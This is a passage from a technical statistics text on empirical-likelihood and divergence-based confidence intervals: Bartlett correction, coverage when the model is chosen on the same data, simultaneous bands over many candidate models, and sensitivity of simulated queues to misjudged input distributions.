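Heavy-tailed losses cause the same problem without such an obvious warning sign. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a loss of 1,000 and the rest have losses between 0 and 1. The rare cases add 1 to the true average, but 90% of samples of 100 contain no such case. In those samples, both the divergence interval and the ordinary interval are narrow and lie well below the true average. The variance is finite, so Owen's theorem still applies, but coverage approaches 95% only when a typical sample contains several rare cases, which takes thousands of observations.

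### Rescaling the chi-square cut-off

Even when the observed losses lie on both sides of the true mean, the cut-off of 3.84 is slightly too small. The chi-square distribution behind it has a mean of 1. In a finite sample, the average of $-2\log R(\mu)$ is closer to $1+b/n$ for some constant $b$ (leaving aside samples whose range misses $\mu$, where it is infinite). The Bartlett correction multiplies the cut-off by the same factor:

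$$3.84\left(1+\frac bn\right).$$

The radius of the ball grows in proportion. DiCiccio, Hall and Romano (1991), in *Empirical Likelihood is Bartlett-Correctable*, proved that for empirical likelihood this one factor corrects the average of the statistic and also corrects the coverage to the next order. The same $b$ therefore works for an 80% interval and a 95% interval. Statisticians had previously known this property only for parametric likelihood. The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't have it.

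For an average loss, *Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order precision* (2010) gives the constant as

$$b=\frac{\alpha_4}{2}-\frac{\alpha_3^2}{3},$$

where $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ are the averages of the third and fourth powers of the standardized loss $(h-\mu)/\sigma$. They measure skewness and the weight of the tails. The constant is 1.5 for normal losses and 3.17 for exponential ones. With 20 exponential losses, the cut-off rises from 3.84 to 4.45 and the interval becomes about 8% wider. Since $b$ is positive for any loss that varies, the correction always widens the interval.

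The same paper also achieves this accuracy in another way. To test whether the true mean could be $m$, it adds an artificial case on the opposite side of $m$ from the sample mean, $b/2$ times as far from $m$ as the sample mean is. This ensures that $m$ is always inside the range of the data. With a sample of 100 zeros, however, the test still rejects positive error rates unless the artificial case is very far away, because giving that case enough weight to produce a positive error rate lowers the likelihood too much.

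The Bartlett correction also does little to improve coverage for error rates. Its theory assumes that the sample mean has a nearly smooth distribution, but the number of errors is a whole number, so coverage jumps as the cut-off passes the value for each possible count. In the example with 20 cases and a true error rate of 10%, $b$ is 1.69 and the corrected cut-off is 4.16. The interval still contains 10% only when there are one to five errors, so its coverage remains 86.7%.

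### Which divergences permit the correction

He and Lam (2021), in *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the theory to other smooth phi-divergences and to a wide class of metrics that aren't plain averages. They first expand both ends of the interval in powers of $1/\sqrt n$, going two terms beyond the standard deviation. They then use an Edgeworth expansion, which refines the central limit theorem with terms for skewness and tail weight, to find how often the true value lies between the two ends. With the usual radius the coverage is

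$$0.95+\frac{A(1.96)\,\nu(1.96)}{n}+O(n^{-3/2}),$$

where $\nu$ is the standard normal density. $A(x)$ is a polynomial in $x$, $x^3$ and $x^5$ whose coefficients depend on the divergence and the distribution of the loss.

The uncorrected coverage error is thus of order $1/n$. Changing the cut-off to

$$3.84\left(1-\frac{A(1.96)}{1.96\,n}\right)$$

cancels the leading term and leaves an error of order $n^{-3/2}$. For empirical likelihood and smooth functions of averages, Song Xi Chen cites an even smaller remaining error, of order $n^{-2}$.

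This adjustment works for every divergence that He and Lam consider, but it generally differs from one confidence level to another. A Bartlett correction in the strict sense uses the same factor at every level, so $A(x)$ must be a multiple of $x$. He and Lam show that this happens only if

$$\phi'''(1)=-2\phi''(1)\quad\text{and}\quad\phi''''(1)=-3\phi'''(1).$$

Reversed KL, the divergence behind empirical likelihood, meets both conditions, and no other member of the Cressie–Read family does. For a plain average it gives $A(x)=-bx$. Half chi-square gives

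$$A(x)=-bx-\frac{8\alpha_3^2-6\alpha_4+36}{36}\,x^3-\frac{\alpha_3^2}{9}\,x^5.$$

The last term does the most damage when losses are skewed, because $1.96^5$ is about 29. Putting numbers into the general formula gives these approximate coverages for uncorrected 95% intervals with 50 cases:

| Divergence | Normal losses | Exponential losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed KL (empirical likelihood) | 94.7% | 94.3% |
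| KL | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Half chi-square (the ordinary interval) | 94.2% | 92.4% |

The choice of divergence made little difference to the interval for 1,000 cases in the running example, but it changes coverage by about two percentage points when the sample is small and the losses are skewed.

The formula also gives a check on Lam's simulation. The shop's loss has a skewness of 1.16 and an $\alpha_4$ of 10.3, so the predicted coverages of the divergence interval are 92.3%, 93.2%, 93.9% and 94.3%. All four are within simulation error of Lam's figures. For the normal interval, the prediction is about 92.5% with 20 demands and 94.4% with 80, but Lam's table gives 96.1% and 96.4%. It isn't clear what explains the gap. Until someone repeats the experiment, the table is only weak evidence that the normal interval is better in small samples.

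He and Lam tested their correction on three metrics, drawing 100,000 samples for each setting. The first two metrics are averages of a function of two independent draws, and the third is the lowest mean squared error that a line through the origin can achieve. The nominal coverage is 95%:

| Metric and divergence | $n$ | Uncorrected | Correction estimated from the sample | Correction from 5,000 extra draws |
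|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped function of gamma draws, reversed KL | 15 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| | 30 | 94.0% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Sine function of heavy-tailed draws, chi-square | 10 | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| | 30 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Lowest mean squared error, reversed KL | 30 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 92.2% |
| | 50 | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.5% |

The correction helps in every row, but in some rows it is not enough. For the third metric with 30 cases, it recovers only one of the 5.5 missing points when the analyst estimates it from the sample. The correction depends on fourth powers of the data, which are hard to estimate from 30 cases. A sample that misses the extreme losses will also produce too small a correction.

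For metrics that aren't averages, the method saves some work because it needs influence functions only up to second order, which describe how the effects of two added cases interact. Correcting the ordinary interval to the same accuracy also requires the third order. He and Lam also found a sign error in the general formula published in 1991. The error doesn't affect the correction for an average loss, but it can matter for metrics that combine several averages, such as a correlation.

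### Comparisons on machine-learning evaluations

Three recent studies have compared confidence intervals for model performance, and none tested a divergence-based interval. They show how difficult the problem is and how well the alternatives work, but not whether a divergence-based interval would have done better or worse.

The largest simulation study is by André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They used the results of 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, and 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results, treated it as the true distribution, and in most settings drew 10,000 samples at each sample size. This is more realistic than assuming a normal or exponential distribution, which didn't fit most of the data. But the coverage is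 still measured against a fitted distribution, which probably underrepresents rare failures missing from the original test set.

The comparison covered normal and Student's $t$ intervals, three kinds of bootstrap, four intervals for proportions, and two intervals based on concentration inequalities, which guarantee their coverage at any sample size. With ten cases, the $t$ interval for the average overlap between the model's outline and the correct one had a typical coverage of 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstraps. For classification accuracy, the Wilson interval had coverage close to 95%, while the simplest bootstrap, the percentile method, reached 91%. With 50 cases, these advantages mostly disappeared. The Hoeffding interval, one of the two with guaranteed coverage, was typically more than three times as wide as the $t$ interval.

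Skewness also explained about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95% for segmentation metrics. Coverage improved most slowly for two metrics that measure the average distance between outlines and have no upper limit. The worst failures for average overlap usually involved outliers, while those for classification mostly involved tests with very unequal class sizes. André and colleagues also warn about intervals that shrink to a point. If the metric takes the same value in every simulated sample, such intervals can have 100% coverage while showing none of the uncertainty about unseen cases.

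An interval can have adequate coverage and still be too wide to be useful. To get an interval 0.1 wide, a typical segmentation study needed about 50 cases and a typical classification study about 250. André and colleagues suggest that classification needs more cases because a right-or-wrong result carries much less information than a pixel-by-pixel comparison of two outlines.

Bowyer and colleagues studied small language-model benchmarks, some with as few as 15 questions. They compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, along with Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for single proportions. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. For questions grouped by passage, only a Bayesian model of the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. The normal interval's coverage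 was too low in small samples, even with a standard error that allowed for the grouping.

The main experiments favored the Bayesian methods because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the methods used as their prior. This match guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones. These results are a good reason not to use the normal interval with a few dozen questions, but they don't bear directly on empirical likelihood.

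Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested similar intervals on samples of 10 to 250 texts. The normal interval's coverage was often below 90% for accurate classifiers and samples under 50, and at some sample sizes it fell to 60% or less. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull intervals all did well. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula.

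Anglin applied the same idea to the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. This raised coverage to about 95% or above for proportions, including those where the ordinary bootstrap had failed. For the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, Anglin added one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. Coverage was then almost always close to 95%, even when only 10% of texts were in the positive class. The ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% with samples of 30 to 100.

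Adding artificial cases would also stop a divergence ball from collapsing. With one error and one correct answer added to the 100 correct cases, the empirical likelihood interval runs from 0.06% to 4.2% instead of being a single point. Anglin did not test this version, so anyone planning to rely on it would need to simulate its coverage first.

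## Intervals when the model was chosen with the same data

All the intervals so far assume that the analyst chose the model before looking at the data used to compute the interval. In practice, analysts often use the same data to choose the model. They may test several models and report the best one, or train a model by minimizing its average loss on the same cases they then use to measure its performance.

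Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error rate of 10% and make independent errors. The analyst tests them on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Each observed error rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and the lowest of 20 such rates is on average 1.87 standard errors too low, so the chosen classifier's observed error rate is about 8.2% on average. Its 95% interval misses the true rate whenever the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors below 10%. The probability that none of the 20 rates is that low is $0.975^{20}\approx0.60$, so coverage is about 60%.

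Minimizing over noisy estimates favours candidates whose errors happen to make them look better than they are. Kuhn and colleagues note that this effect is called overfitting in machine learning, error maximization in finance, and the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

Let $h_\theta$ be the loss of candidate $\theta$, $\mu(\theta)$ its true average, $\hat\mu(\theta)$ its average over the sample, and $\hat\theta$ the candidate with the lowest sample average. The quantity that needs an interval depends on the decision. Someone judging whether a class of models is worth pursuing needs an interval for the best achievable loss, $\mu^*=\min_\theta\mu(\theta)$. Someone about to deploy $\hat\theta$ needs one for $\mu(\hat\theta)$, which can't be lower than $\mu^*$ and may be much higher. A buyer who hasn't yet chosen among the candidates needs intervals for every $\mu(\theta)$ that all hold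 at once.

### The best achievable loss

Duchi and colleagues treat the best achievable loss as a functional of the distribution, so a distribution $Q$ goes in and $\min_\theta E_Q[h_\theta]$ comes out. They keep the ball for a single fixed model, with radius $3.84/(2n)$ around the empirical distribution, and compute the ends of the interval as

$$\text{lower}=\min_\theta\min_Q E_Q[h_\theta],\qquad \text{upper}=\min_\theta\max_Q E_Q[h_\theta].$$

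The upper problem is distributionally robust optimization, since it looks for the candidate with the lowest worst-case loss.

The radius doesn't have to grow, even though there may be infinitely many candidates, because the average loss is flat near its minimum. If $P_0$ changes slightly, the best candidate also changes slightly, but switching to it improves the loss only to second order. To first order, the best achievable loss therefore changes as the loss of the original best candidate $\theta^*$ does. The best achievable loss has influence function $h_{\theta^*}-\mu^*$, the same as if the analyst had fixed $\theta^*$ in advance, and it is still only one number to estimate.

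For example, suppose we predict $y$ by a single number $\theta$, with squared error as the loss. The best $\theta$ is the mean of $y$, and the best achievable loss is its variance. If $y$ is normal with variance 1, the mean of 100 cases is typically off by about 0.1. Fitting $\theta$ to the sample makes the average loss on that sample about 0.01 lower than the best achievable loss, while the true loss of the fitted prediction is about 0.01 higher. The 95% interval extends 0.28 on either side, so neither effect matters much. Both effects shrink like $1/n$, while the width of the interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. So in a smooth problem with few parameters and plenty of data, the same interval also works for $\mu(\hat\theta)$.

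The argument fails if several candidates tie for best. The minimum is then the estimate for whichever tied candidate looks best in the sample, so sampling errors push it down more than up. Duchi and colleagues require a unique minimizer for exact coverage. They also show that without one, in large samples, the upper end covers $\mu^*$ only if no tied candidate's estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. For the 20 classifiers, which all tie, this gives the same 60%.

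Near ties between models are common, though exact ties may be rare. Two classifiers whose true error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points are effectively tied when the standard error is 0.95 points. In theory the problem disappears as $n$ grows, but it remains when many similar models are compared on 1,000 cases.

For a one-sided 95% bound, the constant drops to 2.71, as it did for a fixed model, again assuming a unique minimizer. The upper end is easy to compute if the loss is convex in $\theta$, because the worst case over the ball is then convex too. Computing the lower end generally isn't a convex problem, so Duchi and colleagues find $\hat\theta$ first and then compute the lower end for $\hat\theta$ alone. This doesn't change the coverage in large samples.

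Lam and Zhou (2017), as described by Duchi and colleagues, instead apply empirical likelihood to the condition that the average gradient of the loss is zero at an unconstrained optimum. Their method doesn't require a unique solution, but the loss must be differentiable. The chi-square cut-off has as many degrees of freedom as the rank of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is usually the number of parameters. With 20 parameters the cut-off is 31.4, and the interval extends 5.6 standard errors on either side. This is nearly three times as wide as necessary if the solution is unique.

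### How well these intervals cover the optimum

Duchi and colleagues tested their intervals on three problems. One is to divide an investment among 20 assets, and another is to order 20 products subject to a limit on the total. The third is to choose the single threshold in a standard formula for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst tail. They drew 1,250 samples of each size and compared a chi-square ball with a normal interval around the lowest sample average. Each cell gives the coverage of the divergence interval, then that of the normal interval, in percent:

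| Cases | Portfolio | Ordering | CVaR, normal mixture | CVaR, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2 / 89.2 | 30.1 / 91.4 | 91.8 / 95.0 | 29.0 / 100 |
| 100 | 91.0 / 93.8 | 77.7 / 85.6 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 46.3 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 95.3 / 95.2 | 92.8 / 94.3 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 53.1 / 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 96.4 / 95.5 | 94.7 / 94.9 | 94.4 / 94.4 | 66.9 / 94.7 |
| 100,000 | – | – | – | 94.2 / 94.3 |

Coverage approaches 95%, but sometimes very slowly. With 20 cases and 20 quantities to order, the divergence interval is almost useless, and the normal interval does better in every column until the samples are large. Duchi and colleagues attribute this to optimism remaining in the interval's upper end, which is itself the result of a minimization.

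That explanation makes sense for the two problems with 20 unknowns, but it is less convincing for the last column, where only one parameter is chosen and coverage is still 53% with 1,000 cases. A shortage of extreme losses in the sample can't fully explain the low coverage either, because it should have lowered the normal interval's coverage as well.

### Dependent data

The theory extends to sequences whose dependence fades quickly enough, such as a Markov chain whose dependence on its starting point decays exponentially. As with a fixed model, the ball accounts only for the spread of individual losses, so coverage depends on how much dependence inflates the variance of their average. Here the relevant losses are those of $\theta^*$, which the analyst doesn't know. If successive losses have correlation 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of the average is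 three times what it would be under independence, and the nominal 95% interval covers the optimum 74% of the time.

To fix this, the analyst can estimate the variance of the losses at $\hat\theta$ and their covariances at all lags, then enlarge the radius by the resulting ratio. Long-range covariances are hard to estimate, so Duchi and colleagues also offer a method that avoids them. It splits the sequence into a few long consecutive blocks, computes the upper end in each, removes the robust margin, and uses the variation between blocks to form an interval based on Student's $t$. Each block has to be long enough for its own optimization, because the optimism now depends on the block length rather than $n$. All their simulations used independent data, so we can't tell from them how long the blocks should be.

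### A band that holds for every candidate

Lam started from a different problem, which also comes up when choosing models. Suppose a hospital wants the fastest classifier whose error rate is below 12%. If it only checks which observed error rates are below 12%, a classifier whose true rate is slightly higher passes almost half the time. The hospital needs upper limits on the error rates that hold for all the classifiers at once, so that whichever one it picks meets the requirement.

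For a single model, the likelihood statistic $-2\log R$ is approximately the square of the estimate's error, measured in standard errors. With many candidates there is one such squared error for each, and they all have to be below the cut-off. Lam therefore replaces 3.84 with the 95% quantile of the largest one:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_\theta G(\theta)^2\le q\Big)=0.95,\qquad \eta=\frac{q}{2n}.$$

Here $G$ is a Gaussian process, meaning a collection of jointly normal variables, one for each candidate. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two of them is the correlation between the two candidates' losses in the sample. For a finite list of candidates, simulation gives $q$ directly:

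1. Put the losses in a table with a row for each case and a column for each candidate, and standardize each column.
2. Draw a standard normal number for each case, multiply each row by its number, add up each column, and divide by $\sqrt n$.
3. Record the largest squared column total, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these records as $q$, and compute each candidate's interval as before with $q$ in place of 3.84.

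If the 20 classifiers make unrelated errors, $q$ is 9.1 and each interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side. Suppose the winner made 80 errors in 1,000 cases. The fixed-model interval runs from 6.4% to 9.8% and excludes the true rate of 10%, while the band runs from 5.7% to 10.8% and includes it. If the losses of every pair of classifiers had a correlation of 0.8, as they might for variants of one model, $q$ would be about 7. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this correlation, so it would use about 9.1 in both cases.

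The band covers the selected model, whether the analyst chose it for accuracy, speed or price, because that model is one of the candidates and its interval holds whenever all the intervals do. The band also covers the best achievable loss, which must then lie between the lowest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends. Unlike the interval of Duchi and colleagues, the band doesn't need a unique minimizer. It can be wider than necessary when one candidate is clearly best, since it also protects against errors in candidates that nobody would choose.

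For a continuous range of candidates, Lam uses an approximation from the geometry of random processes. With one parameter it is

$$\Pr\Big(\max_\theta G(\theta)^2\ge u\Big)\approx\Pr(\chi^2_1\ge u)+\frac{\kappa}{\pi}\,e^{-u/2}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much the losses change across the range. If we treat two losses with correlation $r$ as separated by an angle of $\arccos r$, then $\kappa$ is the total angle covered from one end of the range to the other. When the losses at the two ends are uncorrelated and the path between them is direct, $\kappa$ is $\pi/2$ and the 95% cut-off is about 5.5. So an infinite range of similar candidates can have a lower cut-off than 20 unrelated ones.

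Lam tested the band on the shop from the earlier simulations, now with 20 possible order quantities. An interval for one fixed order had coverage of 92% to 95%. The table shows how often the intervals for all 20 orders held at once, with continuous demand:

| Observed demands | Cut-off 3.84 | Lam's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.4% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| 80 | 85.1% | 95.3% |

With demand rounded to five values, the band's coverage was between 94.4% and 95.0%. A ball large enough to contain the whole true distribution covered all 20 orders in 98% to 99% of samples, so it was safe but wider than necessary. The band did well here even in small samples, but this is an easy case because the shop chooses only one number.

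### Minimizing the upper end

The first-order formula for the worst case holds uniformly over $\theta$ under similar conditions, as Duchi and colleagues prove:

$$\max_Q E_Q[h_\theta]\approx\hat\mu(\theta)+1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Choosing the model whose confidence interval has the lowest upper end therefore amounts to adding a penalty for variable losses. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and another has an average loss of 0.102 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 cases, the upper ends are about 0.119 and 0.105, so this rule selects the second model despite its slightly higher average loss.

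Penalizing the standard deviation directly has two drawbacks. When the loss is convex in $\theta$, so is the worst case over the ball, but the penalized objective generally is not. The penalty can also make a better model score worse. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on all 100 cases, and model B is the same except for a loss of 0 on two of them. B's penalized loss is 0.1007, against 0.1 for A, because the two better results add variance. B's worst case over the ball can't exceed 0.1, since no reweighting can raise an average above the highest loss.

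The penalty doesn't remove the optimism that comes from selection. The 20 classifiers have about the same standard deviation, so the one whose interval has the lowest upper end is almost always the one with the fewest errors. Its interval is still wrong 40% of the time.

Nor does the penalty generally produce a better model. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, compares robust and regularized methods with simply minimizing the sample average, which the paper calls empirical optimization. The comparison uses the optimality gap, $\mu(\hat\theta)-\mu^*$. With one parameter, the argument is short. Near the optimum the gap is about $c(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$ for some constant $c$. Empirical optimization misses $\theta^*$ by about $Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is normal with mean zero, and the robust method adds a shift proportional to the square root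 of the radius. Call that shift $s$. The gap becomes

$$c\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+s\right)^2=\frac{cY^2}{n}+\frac{2csY}{\sqrt n}+cs^2.$$

The first term is the gap for empirical optimization. The last term always increases the gap, and the middle one adds noise without lowering the average, because $Y$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The two methods are equivalent in large samples if $s$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and the robust method is clearly worse if $s$ shrinks more slowly. A confidence interval needs a radius proportional to $1/n$, which makes $s$ shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, and the extra terms are then as large as the original gap.

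Suppose we predict an exponentially distributed time with mean 1 by a single number, again with squared error. The sample mean has an expected gap of $1/n$. Minimizing the upper end of the 95% interval instead moves the prediction up by about $1.39/\sqrt n$, to guard against long times, and raises the expected gap to about $2.9/n$. With 100 cases, this is an increase from 0.010 to 0.029, which is small compared with the best achievable loss of 1.

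Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, can reduce expected error. According to Lam, this does not contradict the theorem because the reduction is of order $1/n^2$, which is negligible next to a gap of order $1/n$. The theorem assumes a smooth problem with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample. Lam lists cases outside these conditions where other methods do better, including some inventory problems with little data, sparse problems with many parameters, and some non-smooth problems where a chi-square ball makes the gap shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

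Even where the theorem applies, the upper end is still useful as a guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish excess risk (how far the chosen model falls short of the best one) from out-of-sample disappointment (how far its true loss exceeds its loss on the sample). A high upper end prevents disappointment simply because it is a more pessimistic estimate of the loss. An analyst who wants both a good model and a reliable figure for its loss can minimize the sample average and then report the upper end of the uniform band.

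### Large neural networks and separate test sets

These results are hard to apply to a large neural network evaluated on its own training data. The uniform results require a central limit theorem to hold uniformly over the whole class of losses. It is sufficient that the parameters stay in a bounded set and that the loss changes by at most $M$ times the change in the parameters, where $M$ may vary between cases but has a finite mean square. A network with a smooth loss might satisfy this condition, but the theorems describe the limit in which the network is fixed and the number of cases goes to infinity, whereas many networks have more parameters than training cases.

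The problem appears even in linear regression. With 100 cases, 50 normally distributed inputs and noise with variance 1, the best achievable mean squared error is 1. The fitted model's average squared error on its own data is typically about 0.5, and the fixed-model interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64, but the model's true mean squared error is about 2. A model with more parameters than cases can often fit every training case perfectly. All the training losses are then zero, so every reweighted average is zero at any radius, and even the uniform band gives an interval of zero width.

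The requirement of a unique minimizer is less restrictive than it looks, because ties between networks that make the same predictions are harmless. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, changes its parameters but not its loss on any case. Ties are harmful when networks have the same average loss but make different mistakes. The interval for the best achievable loss also depends on training finding the global minimum, which training doesn't reliably do.

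A separate test set avoids all these difficulties. If the test cases played no part in training, the model is fixed with respect to them, however many parameters it has and however badly the training went. Owen's theorem then applies as before, with radius $3.84/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. The interval is for the true loss of this trained model, not for the best achievable loss or the loss of a model that the analyst later retrains on the training and test data combined.

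The protection ends once the test results influence the choice of model. If the analyst trains 20 networks and uses the test set to choose one, the uniform band applies, just as it did for the 20 classifiers. Only the number of candidates and the correlations between their losses matter, not the size of the networks. If the losses are uncorrelated, $q$ rises from 9.1 for 20 candidates to about 16 for 1,000, which widens the intervals by only about a third.

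This calculation assumes that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test results. But developers often test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. A valid band then has to cover every model that could have arisen, not just the ones they built. If they learn only whether each model passed or failed some threshold, ten rounds could lead to at most 1,023 different models, and a cut-off of about 16.5 covers them all. If they see the exact number of errors each time, there are far too many possible models for such a band to be useful.

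A simpler method is to keep two sets of held-out data, one that developers can use as often as they like to compare models and one that they use only once, to test the final choice. In the example of the 20 classifiers, the winner would have an error rate of about 8.2% on the first set and typically close to 10% on the second, and the ordinary interval around the second figure would have its usual coverage. The interval would lose that coverage if someone used the result to pick a different model.

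## Systems whose output depends on many random draws

In most of the examples so far, each case had its own loss, and performance was the average of those losses. In a simulated queue, however, the hundredth customer's wait depends on all the earlier arrival and service times. The simulation draws all these times from the same two distributions, so an error in the service-time distribution affects every customer.

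With one server and first-come-first-served order, the wait of customer $t$ follows a simple rule. The first customer doesn't wait, so $W_1=0$, and after that

$$W_{t+1}=\max(W_t+S_t-A_t,\;0),$$

where $S_t$ is the service time of customer $t$ and $A_t$ is the time until the next arrival. More generally, write $h(X_1,\dots,X_T)$ for the output of a system that uses $T$ independent draws from $P_0$, and $\mu$ for its average.

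Suppose a factory photographs each defective part twice and runs the classifier, which has a 10% error rate, on both photographs, with independent errors. A defect escapes only if the classifier gets both photographs wrong. If $X_t$ is 1 when the classifier gets photograph $t$ wrong and 0 otherwise, the system's output is $X_1X_2$. An error rate of $q$ therefore gives an escape rate of $q^2$, or 1% here.

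This performance measure is not linear in the distribution. An equal mixture of a distribution with no errors and one with a 20% error rate has an error rate of 10% and an escape rate of 1%, but the average of the two distributions' escape rates is 2%.

Here, a search that can't improve by a small step may not have found the optimum, although it would have for a linear objective over a convex ball. For example, the share of parts on which the two answers disagree is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the error rate. If the permitted error rates run from 30% to 80%, disagreement is 42% at the lower end, peaks at 50% when the error rate is 50%, and falls to 32% at the upper end. A search for the minimum that starts at an error rate of 40% and goes downhill will stop at the lower end, where disagreement is 42%, and miss the true minimum of 32%.

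When a distribution has hundreds of possible values, such dead ends are much harder to recognise. Lam describes the worst-case problem as non-convex and difficult to solve in general, and instead analyses the case where the radius is small.

### The influence of a single value

Lam's expansion replaces the loss with the function

$$g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_0[h(X_1,\dots,X_T)\mid X_t=x].$$

$g(x)$ is the sum, over all the draws, of the expected output when that draw is fixed at $x$ and the others are random. For service times in a queue, $g(10)$ is the expected wait if customer 1 takes ten minutes to serve, plus the expected wait if customer 2 does, and so on for every customer.

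This function gives the influence of $x$ on the whole system. Mix a small share $\epsilon$ of another distribution $Q$ into $P_0$. Each draw then comes from $Q$ with probability $\epsilon$, and the chance that any two particular draws both do is only $\epsilon^2$. To first order we can therefore change one draw at a time and add the effects:

$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(E[h\mid X_t\sim Q]-\mu\big)=\epsilon\,\big(E_Q[g]-E_0[g]\big).$$

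The influence function is $g(x)-E_0[g]$, where $E_0[g]=T\mu$. From here the argument for a single draw goes through with $g$ in place of the loss, and the worst case within a KL radius of $\eta$ is

$$\max_Q E_Q[h]=\mu+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(g)}\,\sqrt\eta+\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}_0(g)}\left(\frac{\kappa_3(g)}{3}+\nu\right)\eta+O(\eta^{3/2}).$$

Only $\nu$ is new. It depends on what happens when two draws change together. Let $G(x,y)$ be the sum of $E_0[h\mid X_t=x,X_s=y]$ over all ordered pairs of different draws. Then

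$$\nu=E_0\big[(G(X,Y)-E_0[G])\,(g(X)-E_0[g])\,(g(Y)-E_0[g])\big],$$

with $X$ and $Y$ independent. Any part of $G$ that is just a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$ averages out, so $\nu$ contains only the interaction.

If the output is an average of $T$ separate losses, there is no interaction, and $g(x)$ is the loss at $x$ plus a constant. The formula then reduces to the earlier one. Here $\mathrm{Var}_0(g)$ is the variance of one loss, not of the average. An average of 100 losses varies much less from run to run than a single loss does, but it is just as sensitive to a change in the distribution, because the change affects all 100.

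For the two photographs, $g(x)=0.1x+0.1x=0.2x$, with standard deviation $0.2\times0.3=0.06$. At a radius of 0.005 the terms are:

| Term | Contribution to the escape rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000% |
| First-order term | 0.600% |
| Skewness of $g$ | 0.027% |
| Interaction, with $\nu=0.000648$ | 0.090% |
| Total | 1.717% |

The exact worst case is 1.72%, the square of the 13.13% error rate found earlier. To first order, the classifier's error rate rises by 3 percentage points, from 10% to 13%, and $0.13^2=0.1^2+2(0.1)(0.03)+0.03^2$. The middle term comes from changing one photograph at a time, and the last, the interaction term of 0.09%, comes from changing both.

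As before, only the first-order term changes sign in the best case. The theorem requires that $g$ vary and that the output be no larger than a sum of light-tailed functions of the separate draws. An output can vary a great deal while $g$ is constant. For example, if the classifier were wrong half the time, the two answers would disagree on half the parts whether or not the first was an error, so $g$ would be constant. Changing the error rate would still reduce disagreement, but only in proportion to $\eta$, so the square-root coefficient is zero.

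### Why the expansion is only local

With a single draw, the worst-case distribution is an exponential tilt by the loss. With many draws, Lam shows that it is a tilt by $g$, except that $g$ has to be calculated with the other draws already coming from the tilted distribution. The solution therefore appears on both sides of its own equation. For the two photographs the equation is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac19\,e^{2\beta q}.$$

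One way to solve the equation is to put a guess for $q$ on the right, compute a new $q$ on the left, and repeat. With $\beta=1.17$ and a first guess of 10%, the iteration gives 12.3%, 12.9% and 13.1%, where it settles. Lam proves that for small enough $\beta$ an iteration of this kind converges to a single solution, and that this solution is optimal for the corresponding penalty on divergence. The expansion comes from tracking how the solution changes as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

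For larger $\beta$, the method can fail because the equation may have several solutions. At $\beta=\log 9\approx2.20$, the equation for the photographs has three, at error rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. We could check all three in this example, but we generally can't check every solution for a queue with a continuous service-time distribution.

### A queue with misjudged service times

Lam's main numerical example has between one and five servers, with customers arriving at a rate of 0.7 per server and exponential service times with a mean of 1. The system starts empty, and the output records whether the hundredth customer waits longer than 1. The arrival distribution is known, so only the service-time distribution can shift. The last column applies the first-order formula at a radius of 0.005 (as before, about a 10% change in the service rate):

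| Servers | Probability of a long wait | Coefficient of $\sqrt\eta$ | First-order worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% | 1.69 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 1.69 | 43.5% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 1.45 | 30.2% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 1.22 | 21.5% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 0.96 | 15.2% |

Adding servers makes long waits rarer and also reduces the coefficient, but by a smaller proportion. The probability of a long wait can rise by about a quarter of its value with one server and by about four fifths with five. A second set of experiments, with gamma-distributed arrivals and uniform service times, had smaller coefficients but a very similar pattern of relative effects.

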